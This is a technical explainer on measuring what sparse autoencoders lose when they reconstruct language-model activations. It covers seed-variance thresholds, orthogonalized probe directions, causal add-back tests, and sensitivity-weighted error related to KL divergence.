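Chanin scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds. Given the variation between runs, two single scores had to differ by at least 0.8 percentage points on the expanded version with five latents per concept, and by at least 3.5 points on the standard version with one latent, for the comparison to be reliable. These thresholds apply to one comparison at a time, so a researcher who checks dozens of scores needs stricter ones.

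Errors measured along different directions may also overlap. Suppose the probe directions for "French" and "Romance language" have a cosine of 0.9. An error of length 1 along the first direction also has a component of length 0.9 along the second. Adding the squares gives 1.81, although the total squared error is 1. To avoid this double counting, a researcher can replace each direction after the first with the part of it that is perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The squared errors along these new directions add up to the squared error within the space that the original directions span.

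A probe may also read a concept that the model doesn't use. *Representation biases* recommends requiring both that researchers can decode a concept and that changing it alters the system's behavior as expected. For an SAE, a simple version of the second test is to add back only the lost component, (u·e)u, and run the rest of the model. If this improves the predictions more than adding back an equally large part of the error along other directions, the later layers probably use u. Probe accuracy alone is not enough, because deleting PC1 damages every model but barely affects the probes.

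### Weighting error by the model's sensitivity

Sensitivity-weighted error multiplies the squared error along each direction by how strongly the model's predictions respond to a small change in that direction. Because the weights are computed from the model, no one has to list directions in advance. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) describes this weighting as a measure of distance in activation space, the pullback Fisher–Rao metric, and contrasts it with the ordinary Euclidean distance that SAEs minimize.

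The calculation has a close connection to unembedding directions. Let δₐ be the change that a small error causes in the score of token a, and let πₐ be the token's original probability. The KL divergence is then approximately

½ × the sum over all pairs of tokens of πₐπ_b(δₐ − δ_b)².

Sensitivity-weighted error therefore combines the errors in every score gap, giving the most weight to gaps between two likely tokens. If two tokens each have a probability of 50%, changing the gap between their scores by 0.33 causes a KL divergence of about 0.013. If their probabilities are 99% and 1%, the same change causes a divergence of about 0.0005.

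In the French example, the mean squared error along u is 1.06. If the sensitivity along u is 0.2, losing the concept causes an average KL divergence of about 0.11, a substantial effect for a direction with 1% of the variance. If the later layers ignore u, the sensitivity and the weighted error are both zero, even though the probe's accuracy falls to 50%.

Braun and colleagues identified a direction in GPT-2 that has little effect on the output. The standard SAE represented this direction faithfully, but the SAE trained to match the model's output and later layers did not. Squared error along the direction would therefore be lower for the standard SAE, while sensitivity-weighted error would be nearly the same for both.

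Sensitivity-weighted error can miss errors that measuring along chosen directions would catch. If it covers only the next token's probabilities, it ignores information that the model will need later in the text. A French direction might hardly affect the next token when that token is a number, but matter a lot for the following sentence. Including the predictions at later positions fixes this but takes more computation. The approximation also holds only for small errors, so for a typical SAE it is safer to insert the reconstruction and measure the KL divergence directly.

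Neither the weighted error nor the KL divergence identifies what the SAE lost. If the KL divergence is high on French text, the SAE may have lost information about the language, the subject of the sentence or the position in the paragraph. Probes and score gaps can test each of these explanations.
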